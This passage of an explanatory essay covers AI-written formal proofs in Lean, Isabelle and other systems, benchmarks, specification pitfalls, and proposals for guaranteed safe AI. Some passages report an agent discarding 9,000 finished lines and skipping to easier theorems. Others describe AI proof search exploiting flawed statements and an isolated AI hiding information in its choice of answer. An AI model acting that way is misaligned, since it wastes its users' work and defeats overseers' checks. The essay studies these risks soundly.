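These defences soon faced a large test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and he said he was publishing it before mastering much of the mathematics around it. It was a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for any referee to read, so confidence in it had to come almost entirely from software.

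A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. Volunteers wrote a short separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They used the comparator and con-leche to confirm that Alpöge had proved that statement. They then checked the exported proof with Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages.

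A bogus proof could have passed all these checks only if every checker had a flaw, including two with soundness proofs. Passing them all is far stronger evidence than acceptance by Lean's kernel alone, which also accepted the Collatz disproof.

The extra checks were quick. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news digest, gives times for one volunteer, Sutherland. nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 files after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps that five of them had hit. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick behind the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

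## Do AI systems write proofs better in one foundation than in another?

Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, and OpenAI used Lean for its Navier–Stokes proof. By themselves, these results don't show that dependent type theory suits AI systems better than set theory or higher-order logic. A team that moves from Lean to Isabelle changes the library, the automation and the amount of available training data along with the logic, and often the language model too.

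*TreeThink* (2026), which presents software for searching through possible proofs, reports scores on miniF2F, a set of competition problems available in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The best search method proved 57.4% of them in Lean, 65.1% in Isabelle and 2.0% in Rocq. Lean and Rocq have closely related type theories, so the logic can hardly explain the 55-point gap between them. But the Lean runs used a model trained to write Lean proofs, while the Rocq runs used a small general-purpose one, because few public models specialise in Rocq. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger general model, proved 198 of 244 miniF2F theorems in Rocq, or 81%, with only the compiler to help it.

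### One topology textbook in two foundations

Two projects that used AI agents to formalize the same book, James Munkres' *Topology*, come closest to a controlled comparison. Topology is the study of continuity and of properties, such as connectedness, that continuous deformation preserves.

*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes the earlier project, which used Megalodon, a proof assistant whose foundation is a set theory built on higher-order logic. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive et al., 2026) describes the later project, in which Urban also took part.

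| | Megalodon | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT 5.2 | ChatGPT 5.2, then Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Dates | 22 December 2025 to 4 January 2026 | 2 March to 3 April 2026, with 24 active days |
| Lines written | about 130,000 | 85,472 |
| Missing proofs at the end | many | none |
| Share of subscription cost | about $100 | about $160 for the Claude phase |

The subscription prices understate how much computing was used. At metered prices, the Claude phase would have cost $8,895, and Urban's hourly cost readings for Megalodon rose by nearly $900 in about three days.

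Both projects ran the agent in a loop. A script watched the agent's terminal and, whenever it had been idle for a minute, sent the same prompt telling the agent to follow a file of instructions. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. He mostly worked on improving the instructions when something went wrong. For example, he added a rule against discarding finished work after the agent threw away 9,000 lines. He also intervened twice to make the agent finish a famous theorem instead of moving on to easier ones.

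In the Isabelle project, people wrote none of the formal text either. A person wrote 129 of the 764 prompts in the log of the Claude phase. Of those 129, 59 corrected the agent's behaviour, most often because it had called a powerful tactic that ran for minutes without finishing.

#### What the proof lengths measure

The two versions differ most visibly in the length of individual proofs. Urysohn's lemma says that for any two disjoint closed sets in a normal space (one where disjoint closed sets have disjoint open neighbourhoods), there is a continuous function that is 0 on one set and 1 on the other. Tietze's theorem says that a continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of a normal space extends to the whole space. Urysohn's metrization theorem gives conditions under which a distance function can define a space's topology.

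| Theorem | Megalodon, main proof | Isabelle, main proof | Isabelle, whole section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urysohn's lemma | 2,964 | 287 | 3,126 |
| Urysohn's metrization theorem | 2,174 | 1,196 | 3,373 |
| Tietze's theorem | 10,369 | 324 | 3,597 |

The Megalodon proof is ten times as long as the main Isabelle proof for Urysohn's lemma and 32 times as long for Tietze's theorem. Most of the difference arises because the Isabelle agent moved much of the work into helper lemmas, 20 for Urysohn's lemma and 18 for Tietze's theorem, so the main proofs mostly assemble earlier results. With the helpers and definitions included, the Isabelle version of Urysohn's lemma is slightly longer than the Megalodon proof. This comparison is also imperfect, because the Megalodon line count leaves out lemmas that the proof relies on.

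The Megalodon proof of Tietze's theorem is so long partly because the agent first tried an approach that failed. The proof in Munkres's textbook sums an infinite series of functions, but the book doesn't introduce the necessary facts about convergence until eight sections later. The agent was trying to follow the book's order, so it wrote out the first 12 terms one at a time instead. After almost four hours it gave up and moved the later material forward. About 6,000 lines from the failed attempt remain in the finished proof, which doesn't use them. Without them, the proof would be about 4,400 lines, not far from the 3,597 lines of the whole Isabelle section.

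Two Isabelle/HOL proofs of the metrization theorem allow a comparison within a single foundation. Paulson's, written with Claude Opus 4.6 in about two and a half hours, takes 275 lines, less than a quarter of the textbook project's 1,196. He used the existing library's type classes for topological spaces, while the textbook project's agent defined topological spaces from scratch as a set with a collection of subsets, as Munkres and set theorists do. Using the library therefore made a bigger difference to the length of this proof than changing from Megalodon to Isabelle, where the ratio is less than two to one.

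#### What Isabelle's automation added

Isabelle's library and automation, more than its logic, explain why the Isabelle version has no gaps. Isabelle came with the real numbers and a large body of analysis. Megalodon had basic set theory and a construction of the real numbers, so the agent had to develop much of the analysis itself.

Isabelle also has Sledgehammer, which calls external provers. The agent learned to start with only an outline of the proof, with the placeholder `sorry` at every step. Isabelle checked that the outline was well formed, and a single run of Sledgehammer then tried to fill all the placeholders. If Sledgehammer couldn't prove a step, the agent broke it into smaller ones. Megalodon's equivalent tool can call external provers, but it doesn't select relevant facts or turn the answers into Megalodon proofs, so ChatGPT had to write nearly every step in detail.

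The same automation also caused trouble in this project. Isabelle's thousands of rewrite rules, which Paulson had cited as an advantage of simple type theory, could send the general-purpose tactic `auto` into a long, fruitless search. Bryant and colleagues eventually banned the agent from using any tactic in a new outline. They conclude that Isabelle needed more supervision than Megalodon, which has a simple checker and fully explicit proofs.

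The shorter proofs are probably not mainly due to a different model, because Bryant and colleagues credit ChatGPT 5.2, which Urban also used, with the chapters containing all three theorems in the table. But the Isabelle project began two months later and benefited from Urban's experience, and it mostly leaves out the exercises that the Megalodon version includes. The two projects are therefore good evidence that agents can formalize a textbook in either set theory or higher-order logic, but weak evidence about which is easier for them.

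### Scores on shared problems

Competition problems allow comparisons of more systems, but the easier sets are now barely informative in Lean. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares four Lean models on miniF2F's 244 test problems. All four solved 83% of the problems, and only 22 problems were not solved by any model. Jiang and colleagues cite a score of 99.6%. Some of this success reflects familiarity with the problems. On altered versions of the same statements, the share that none of the four models solved rose from 9% to 14%.

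In Rocq, miniF2F scores with the same set of tools ranged from 33% to 80% depending on the model, according to *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026). In *TreeThink*, a general coding model with 14 billion parameters working in Isabelle beat the specialised Lean model. The Lean model was ahead on a single attempt, by 49.4% to 42.2%, but search added 23 points in Isabelle and only 8 in Lean. Isabelle's automation may have helped, but this comparison can't show whether it did, because the models were also different.

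Results on PutnamBench, which collects problems from a harder competition for university students, show how much the effort spent on each problem matters. On the Lean leaderboard of January 2026, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), GPT-5 solved 28 of 672 problems when allowed ten tool calls for each. Aleph Prover solved 668, at an average cost of $68 per problem. Both entries use the same logic and library. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) lists five Lean systems that solved between 10 and 12 of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition.

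PutnamBench also has Isabelle and Rocq versions, but formal statements of the same problem may not be equally hard to prove. *claimcheck* (2026), a study of whether formal statements match their informal originals, found that the Lean and Isabelle versions contain different numbers of numerals in 63% of the problems that have both. This is a crude measure, since equivalent statements can easily differ in this way. Still, whoever writes a formal statement chooses how to represent the objects in it, and some choices make the proof easier.

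#### Programs with proofs

*Vericoding* means generating a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models in Dafny, Verus and Lean in September 2025, so its scores are best read as history:

| Task set | Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Verina | Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
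| DafnyBench | Dafny | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| FVAPPS | Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The Lean row covers different tasks from the others, so it isn't evidence that Lean is harder than Dafny. DafnyBench is also easier in one respect, because the program already exists and the model only adds the annotations needed to verify it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the previous best score on DafnyBench was about 68%.

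The two Verina rows are more informative. Dafny and Verus take a similar approach to proof, since both rely on an automatic solver. Yet GPT-5, the best model in both languages, succeeded two and a half times as often in Dafny. Verus programs must also satisfy Rust's strict rules about memory, and the models' training data probably contained less Verus code. Since two such similar systems can differ this much, the differences between Lean and Isabelle may not come from their logics.

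Dafny's solver fills in steps that a Lean user must prove with tactics and library lemmas, so a model has less to write. However, no small kernel rechecks the solver's result.

### Software proofs in Isabelle

The verification of the operating-system kernel seL4, a large project outside Lean, provides a different kind of evidence. The original proof took about 20 person-years and contained over 100,000 lines, for around 10,000 lines of C. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Earlier fine-tuned models had proved 88 of the benchmark's 1,077 test theorems, or 8%.

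General models had trouble even with short proofs. One example is the seL4 theorem that swapping two access permissions leaves no dangling pointers (references to memory that no longer holds a valid object). The human proof takes three lines. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both recognised the setting and chose some of the right tactics, but they misused a project-specific tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of error messages didn't help.

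He and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, on seL4's own proofs. The project has only about 20,000 theorems, and its scripts are hard to learn from because they list commands without showing what each one does. The team replayed the scripts in Isabelle and recorded the remaining goals before every step. A five-step proof yields five training examples, each pairing the remaining goals with the expert's next step.

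To prove a new theorem, the model suggests several next steps and Isabelle tries them. A set of rules repairs some of the steps that fail. Isabelle's counterexample finders, Nitpick and QuickCheck, discard any branch that leads to a false goal, and the search continues from the branch the model rates highest. If the search still gets stuck, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof. When people worked with the system, it reduced the expert effort of writing proofs by 79.8% on average.

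The seL4 results show that a team can do well with a few thousand pages of local proofs and strong symbolic tools, even without much general training data. A team verifying a neural-network library would face a similar shortage in any system, because most public training data is about pure mathematics. The results don't show that seL4 would have been harder in Lean, since nobody has run the same benchmark there.

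### Why most AI work uses Lean

*LAMP* (2026), which presents a system for generating Lean proofs, states that the overwhelming majority of recent research on language-model provers targets Lean 4. Some earlier work used Metamath or Isabelle, whose logics have not become less suitable since. GPT-f, an early language-model prover, worked in Metamath, and the maintainers of Metamath's main library accepted 23 of its shortened proofs. Much of the early work on translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements used Isabelle.

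Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, is one reason for the change. It gives a model a single, connected set of definitions and lemmas across most of undergraduate mathematics and well beyond, and every proof in it is a worked example. But this advantage depends on the subject. *LAMP* concerns combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of letters. The most substantial existing library for that subject is in Isabelle, but *LAMP* starts a new one in Lean.

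Lean's tools are another reason. *SCOPE* (2026), which applies ideas from Lean provers to ordinary programming, credits LeanDojo with making it easy for learning systems to extract proof states, find relevant lemmas and run standard tests. Other researchers could then build on the same interface. Even work in other systems now borrows from Lean. For example, the Rocq statements of the 2025 Putnam problems came from Lean versions that two other groups had written.

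Tools that help agents write proofs in one proof assistant don't always help in another. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* describes a set of tools developed for agents in Rocq and then copied to Lean. In Rocq, agents solved more problems with these tools than with the compiler alone, but on 60 Putnam problems in Lean, they solved no more. They solved more with an established set of Lean tools, although the copied tools were cheaper and faster. The test doesn't isolate the quality of the tools, because the model used, Claude Sonnet, may have seen the problems' published Lean solutions or trained with the established tools.

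#### Rewarding accepted proofs

Reinforcement learning also widens Lean's lead. A model attempts many proofs, Lean checks them without human grading, and training makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. In July 2025, Justin Asher wrote on Lean's discussion forum that groups had obtained enough practice problems by translating mathematics into Lean automatically and using the type checker to filter out malformed statements. He said they then trained models by searching for proofs, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing, and that groups were increasingly teaching general language models to write Lean code directly.

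Isabelle, Rocq or Megalodon could supply the same reward, because each can accept or reject a proof. The difficulty is getting started. If a model proves a theorem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k .$$

If a model makes eight attempts and each has probability $p = 0.5$ of success, it almost always produces an accepted proof to learn from. With $p = 0.01$, it does so about 8% of the time. A model that already writes decent Lean therefore learns more from the same amount of computation in Lean than in a language it hardly knows.

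#### OpenAI's manuscripts

The companies with the strongest models have mostly settled on Lean. Axiom, a start-up, pairs readable papers with Lean proofs, its founding mathematician Ken Ono told Axios (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each.

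Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have been formalized in Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. A proof assistant would normally catch such an error, so the formalized share matters when a release is too large for referees to check. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI plans to add more formalizations.

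Press reports on the October release don't name the checkers that OpenAI used. More is known about a smaller August release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined the release's files and found no placeholders, added axioms or uses of `native_decide` in the ten main proofs. The accompanying data list only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI also included separate statement files so that others could recheck the proofs with the comparator, which Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization also uses to verify submissions automatically.

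### Will Lean's lead last?

The case for choosing Lean for its lead is that the lead is self-reinforcing. Each large AI-written proof can become training data for the next model, and each new user has a reason to improve the library and tools. The lead matters most to teams that can't use the strongest commercial models, perhaps because their code is confidential. They need a small model they can run themselves, and *TreeThink*'s scores suggest how much harder it is to find a good one for Rocq. Lean also has an unusual number of independent checkers because of the scrutiny that followed the kernel faults of 2026.

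However, strong general models already do well in systems they have seen little of. Urban chose an almost unknown proof assistant and still formalized most of a textbook. He considers the result a reality check for people who insist on one popular system, and expects AI formalization to become common in all proof assistants. John Harrison has since used a similar method in HOL Light for topology and an entire probability textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 81% on miniF2F in Rocq. An agent can read the library, try a proof, study the error message and try again, so it depends less on having memorised the language. Automatic translation could also make Lean's data available in other systems, and *ITPEval* (2026) now tests such translation in all 12 directions between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light.

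The evidence for this more optimistic view comes mainly from textbooks and competitions, where a proof is already known and the agent has to write it formally. On such problems, the choice of system already seems to matter less than the choice of model. The best-known AI proofs of open problems are in Lean, and nobody has published an attempt to produce them in another system with the same models. Lean therefore has the only substantial record on new mathematics, but this may be because its users chose it first.

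Neither argument is a reason to move an existing verification project to Lean. The models that failed on seL4 lacked information about that project's own lemmas and tactics, and rewriting the project in Lean would not have supplied it. A team with thousands of proofs in Isabelle or Rocq can train a small model on them, as He and colleagues did. To translate those proofs, the team would first have to reproduce the specialised tactics they depend on.

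## What can a checked proof get wrong in any foundation?

A team can choose the proof assistant its AI model works best with, use a kernel without soundness bugs, and still prove a theorem about the wrong thing. The mistake is then in the theorem's statement, in a definition, or in the match between the formal model and the real system. No foundation prevents such mistakes, but some make certain ones easier to notice.

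### True for the wrong reason

Paulson gives the example of a paper that assumed every complex number is nonzero. Zero is a complex number, so the assumption contradicts the library, and anything follows from a contradiction. It is an easy slip to make. Compare

$$\forall z.\ \big(z \neq 0 \Rightarrow C(z)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\forall z.\ z \neq 0) \Rightarrow \forall z.\ C(z).$$

The first formula is true only if $C$ holds for every nonzero number. The second has a false assumption, so it holds whatever $C$ is. Both are well typed, and every kernel accepts a proof of the second.

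In any foundation, an author can check a theorem's assumptions by proving that some example satisfies them all. For the bound on $f$, the input $(0, 0)$ is enough. For the second formula above, no example exists, and an author who tried to find one would soon see why.

Higher-order logic (HOL) does part of this check automatically if the user puts the assumptions into a type. Suppose a user defines a type of permitted inputs but swaps the bounds, so every entry must be at least 1 and at most 0. Isabelle/HOL does not create the type until the user proves that it has a member, which is impossible here. Lean accepts the empty type, which makes every claim about "all inputs" true. But if the swapped bounds are ordinary assumptions of the theorem, Isabelle/HOL accepts them too.

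A definition can also be consistent but fail to match its name. Suppose a library defines "$N$ classifies $x$ as digit $j$" to mean that the score for $j$ is at least as high as every other score. A broken network that outputs zero for every digit then classifies every image as every digit. Someone could prove that it classifies a test image correctly however much the image changes. Type checking wouldn't catch this fault, but trying to prove that no image belongs to two classes would.

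These slips matter more when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. When AI-generated proofs of a set of challenge problems were about to appear, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that subtle errors in a formal statement can allow a proof "on a technicality", particularly if an AI also wrote the statement.

Proof search makes the problem worse because wrong statements are often easier to prove. Viennot and colleagues' experts found errors in 2% of machine-translated statements. At that rate, 1,000 translated open problems would include about 20 wrong statements. If half of those were easy to prove and the AI could solve 1% of the other 980 problems, it would produce about ten proofs of wrong statements and ten genuine solutions. The last two rates are invented to show why a low translation error rate isn't enough. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the volunteers used a statement that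 experts had vetted before the proof existed.

### Dividing by zero

Lean's Mathlib and the main HOL libraries define $x/0$ to be $0$. This causes no contradiction because the law $x \cdot (1/x) = 1$ still requires $x \neq 0$. It also simplifies some laws, such as $(a+b)/c = a/c + b/c$, which holds for every $c$.

The convention misleads when a zero denominator makes a claim true by accident. Suppose a theorem bounds the relative error of a computed value $\hat y$:

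$$\frac{|\hat y - y|}{|y|} \le 0.01 .$$

When the correct value $y$ is 0, the left side is 0 whatever $\hat y$ is, so the theorem holds even if the program returns a million. Writing $|\hat y - y| \le 0.01\,|y|$ fixes this, because it requires $\hat y$ to be 0 when $y$ is 0.

The car controller has a similar problem. It has to keep the gap above $v^2/2B$, where $B$ is the braking strength. If $B = 0$, the formula gives a stopping distance of 0, so a car without brakes counts as safe at any positive gap. Trying to prove that braking prevents a crash would reveal that $B$ has to be positive, but proving only that the controller keeps the required gap might not.

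Lamport and Paulson, in *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?* (1999), prefer to leave $1/0$ unspecified. In untyped set theory it might then be $\sqrt 2$ or the set of all real numbers. The relative-error claim can't be proved at $y = 0$ under this convention, so the author would notice the missing case. In higher-order logic an unspecified $1/0$ is at least known to be a real number. Lamport and Paulson concede that this could let someone verify an algorithm that divides by zero when it runs, though they think it seldom matters in practice. The proof assistant PVS instead requires a proof that the denominator isn't zero before it accepts a division.

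Deployed software handles division by zero differently from Mathlib. Image networks often subtract an image's average brightness from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. For a uniformly grey image, this gives $0/0$, which is 0 in Mathlib. Floating-point hardware returns "not a number", which usually spreads through the later layers. Developers can avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator in both the program and the formal model.

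### Typed and untyped specifications

In 1995 Leslie Lamport wrote a polemic called *Types Considered Harmful*. A journal editor suggested publishing it with a rebuttal by Paulson, and Lamport and Paulson decided to write one article presenting both sides.

Their case against types begins with an array $A$ whose positions are natural numbers, and two natural numbers $i$ and $j$. The formula

$$i - j \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; A[i-j] = A[i-j]$$

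is harmless, but a simple type checker rejects it because $i - j$ is an integer and might be negative. The checker doesn't take the condition on the left into account. PVS does, but this has its own costs. The user can no longer give the right-hand side a name of its own, because it is ill-typed without the condition. Type checking can also require difficult proofs, and mistakes in PVS's rules for such types had caused several soundness bugs.

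Types can also force a specification into an awkward shape. In a distributed system that Lamport helped specify, a node receives one kind of message and sends out other kinds that share many of its fields. In set theory, one operator can copy whatever fields two messages share, but a simple type system needs a separate operator for each pair of message types. The practical alternative is to give every message the same large type with every possible field, but then the type no longer distinguishes one kind of message from another.

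The argument for types is that they help software tools. A type checker finds errors even in specifications that nobody will ever verify, and in 1999 that was most specifications. Types also save steps in mechanical proofs, because set theory requires proving set membership separately. Lamport and Paulson suggest writing specifications in set theory and adding type annotations that a tool checks and the user can overrule.

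#### A network's input domain

The same choice arises for a network $N$ that takes a number between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be an input and $\delta$ a small disturbance. The claim to state is

$$0 \le x + \delta \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; N(x + \delta) \le 1 .$$

If the type of $N$ allows only inputs between 0 and 1, this is the array problem again, because $x + \delta$ has the type of a real number. A Lean user can solve it by naming the condition and passing its proof to $N$ along with the number. In higher-order logic, users usually define $N$ on all real numbers and keep the range as an assumption, while in set theory the formula needs no change.

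If the user forgets the condition, the result depends on the approach. With the restricted type, Lean reports an error at once. With $N$ defined on all reals, the claim covers more inputs than intended and may be false, in which case the proof fails and the user looks for the reason. In set theory, $x + \delta$ may lie outside the domain of $N$. The default value of $N(x + \delta)$ could then make the claim true by accident, as happened when $f$ received one input instead of two.

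A restricted type hides an assumption from readers by moving it out of the theorem and into a definition elsewhere. If a variable $n$ has the type of natural numbers, for example, a step that sets $n$ to $n - 1$ can happen only when $n$ is positive, although nothing in the formula shows this. Lamport overlooked a condition of this kind and wrote incorrect proofs for a few algorithms.

Ordinary types also miss mistakes of scale. Suppose a network expects pixel values from 0 to 255, but the theorem covers values from 0 to 1. Both are real numbers, so the statement type-checks, but the theorem covers only almost completely black images. Separate types for raw and rescaled pixels would catch the mistake in Lean or Isabelle, but the proof would need explicit conversions between them.

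Lamport and Paulson argue that anyone reasoning about a specification will easily find the errors a type checker catches, but they assume a person does the reasoning. When an AI writes the proof, a person may read only the statement, which is then much like the specifications that nobody verified in 1999. Catching type errors early is therefore more valuable for AI-written proofs than it was for the hand proofs Lamport had in mind. Lamport and Paulson also called dependent type theories cumbersome and not widely used, a judgment that is outdated now that Lean is popular.

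### Properties without a definition

Some specifications are missing because nobody knows how to write them. Robustness around a test image $x_0$ is easy to state:

$$\forall x.\ \Big(\max_k |x_k - x_{0,k}| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(N, x) = \mathrm{class}(N, x_0)\Big).$$

The formula only compares the network's output on $x_0$ with its outputs on nearby images. If the network misclassifies the pedestrian in $x_0$ as a lamp post, a proof of robustness shows that it will make the same error on every nearby image.

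A car maker wants the network to report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one, but "the image shows a pedestrian" has no accepted formal definition. We can name the set of all such images in set theory, or declare a type called `PedestrianImage` in Lean, but neither gives us a rule for deciding which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. If someone had such a rule and a computer could run it quickly, there would be little need to train the network.

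One partial substitute is for a person to label $x_0$ and assume that changes smaller than $\varepsilon$ don't remove the pedestrian, which covers small regions around a finite number of photographs. Another is for an engineer to write a program that draws pedestrians in many positions and kinds of light, then prove the claim for every image the program can produce. This covers much more, but the result applies to real photographs only as far as the drawings resemble them. The collision-avoidance networks in earlier examples are easier to specify because their inputs are already distances, angles and speeds.

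### Programs outside the proof

Even a good specification may cover only part of a system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes a test of lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

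The test used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to crash it. Claude, Anthropic's model, ran the campaign on a copy of lean-zip without the theorems and documentation, so that signs of verification wouldn't lead it to stop early. In about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs, the campaign found no memory faults in the code generated from lean-zip's Lean source, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

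One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. It used the file size recorded in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime requested $n + 24$ bytes of memory. For $n$ close to $2^{64}$, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the program could write far past the end of the memory it received. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026.

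The theorem doesn't fully explain the impressive clean result for the rest of the program. It covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send files made in other ways. The theorem would also hold for a compressor that returned its input unchanged, though the project proved facts about the compression algorithm as well. Much of the protection against memory faults probably comes from Lean being a memory-safe language, so an unverified program in another such language might have had it too.

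#### Exporting a different network

When a verifier analyses an exported copy of a network, the copy can also lack part of the original program. George and colleagues point out that some exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs, so they can miss a branch that this run didn't take.

Suppose a programmer writes the running example with a branch that returns $x_1 - x_2$ if $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ otherwise. An exporter that runs it on $(0.75, 0.25)$ records only the subtraction $x_1 - x_2$. A verifier can then prove that the output is at most 0 whenever $x_1 \le x_2$. The proof is valid for the exported graph, but at $(0, 1)$ the graph returns −1 and the program returns 1.

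George and colleagues list other sources of drift, including changes between versions of an operator, conversions between number formats, and layers that behave differently in training and in use. Comparing the outputs of both versions on test inputs can reveal these differences if the tests reach every branch.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed applying formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. The research lab Ink & Switch explains the proposal's three parts. The world model predicts the results of an action, the specification states which results are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification.

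In the car controller example, the equations of motion are the world model, the specification is that the gap stays positive, and the proof tools are the verifier. For larger systems, the specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification derives guarantees from complete sets of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have for the real world. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, engineers couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that a useful specification of biological safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think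 such software can replace work on the safety of generally capable AI.

Defenders reply that the slow adoption of formal methods in the past is weak evidence, because AI will make both attackers and proof tools much stronger. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a US defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This supports the case for verified software, but it doesn't answer Dickson's point about biology.

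Dalrymple himself asks for less than a proof that an AI is safe. In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compares unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel. The AI works in isolation and outputs a program, perhaps containing a small neural network, and a proof that the program meets its specification. Ideally, the specification has enough tie-breaking rules that only one answer satisfies it, so the AI can't hide anything in its choice of answer. The world model then has to describe only what the program will control. If that is a power grid, Dickson's objection still applies to the model of the grid. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs. These could reveal a bad model, though agreement with the observations wouldn't prove the model correct.

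#### The British programme

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only under such guarantees.

Both parts of the plan have changed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so quickly that paying a team to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA cancelled that part and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple has since left, and Nora Ammann now runs the programme. She thinks timely international agreement is less likely than before and has shifted the programme's aim to making society more resilient, starting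 with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the first demonstration.

Ammann describes the programme's bet on category theory, which studies objects through the relations between them, and on diagrams. The programme chose these for its formal language instead of any of the three main families of foundations. Engineers already use many kinds of diagram, such as circuits and Petri nets, which show how resources move through a process. The programme wants one underlying language in which people can define and combine these diagrams. The language should handle both discrete and continuous states, and probabilities that may themselves be uncertain.

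According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Dalrymple narrowed this work to software for programming with category theory, a general theory of building systems from parts, and example applications. A "thesis" of about 300 pages explaining the whole set-up was due in September 2026. Ink & Switch describes one experimental tool, alifib, a proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. Lynch's *An introduction to the geolog project* (2026) presents another, a language still under development. The Cognitive Revolution also mentions Kolm, an early-stage proof database designed to work with Lean, so the programme's tools may be used alongside an existing foundation instead of replacing it.

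A common language for diagrams could help engineers read a model of a power grid and so spot a missing connection. People would still have to supply the data and decide which outcomes are acceptable. Ammann expects that people will have to put more of their trust in specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. The programme therefore also funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.
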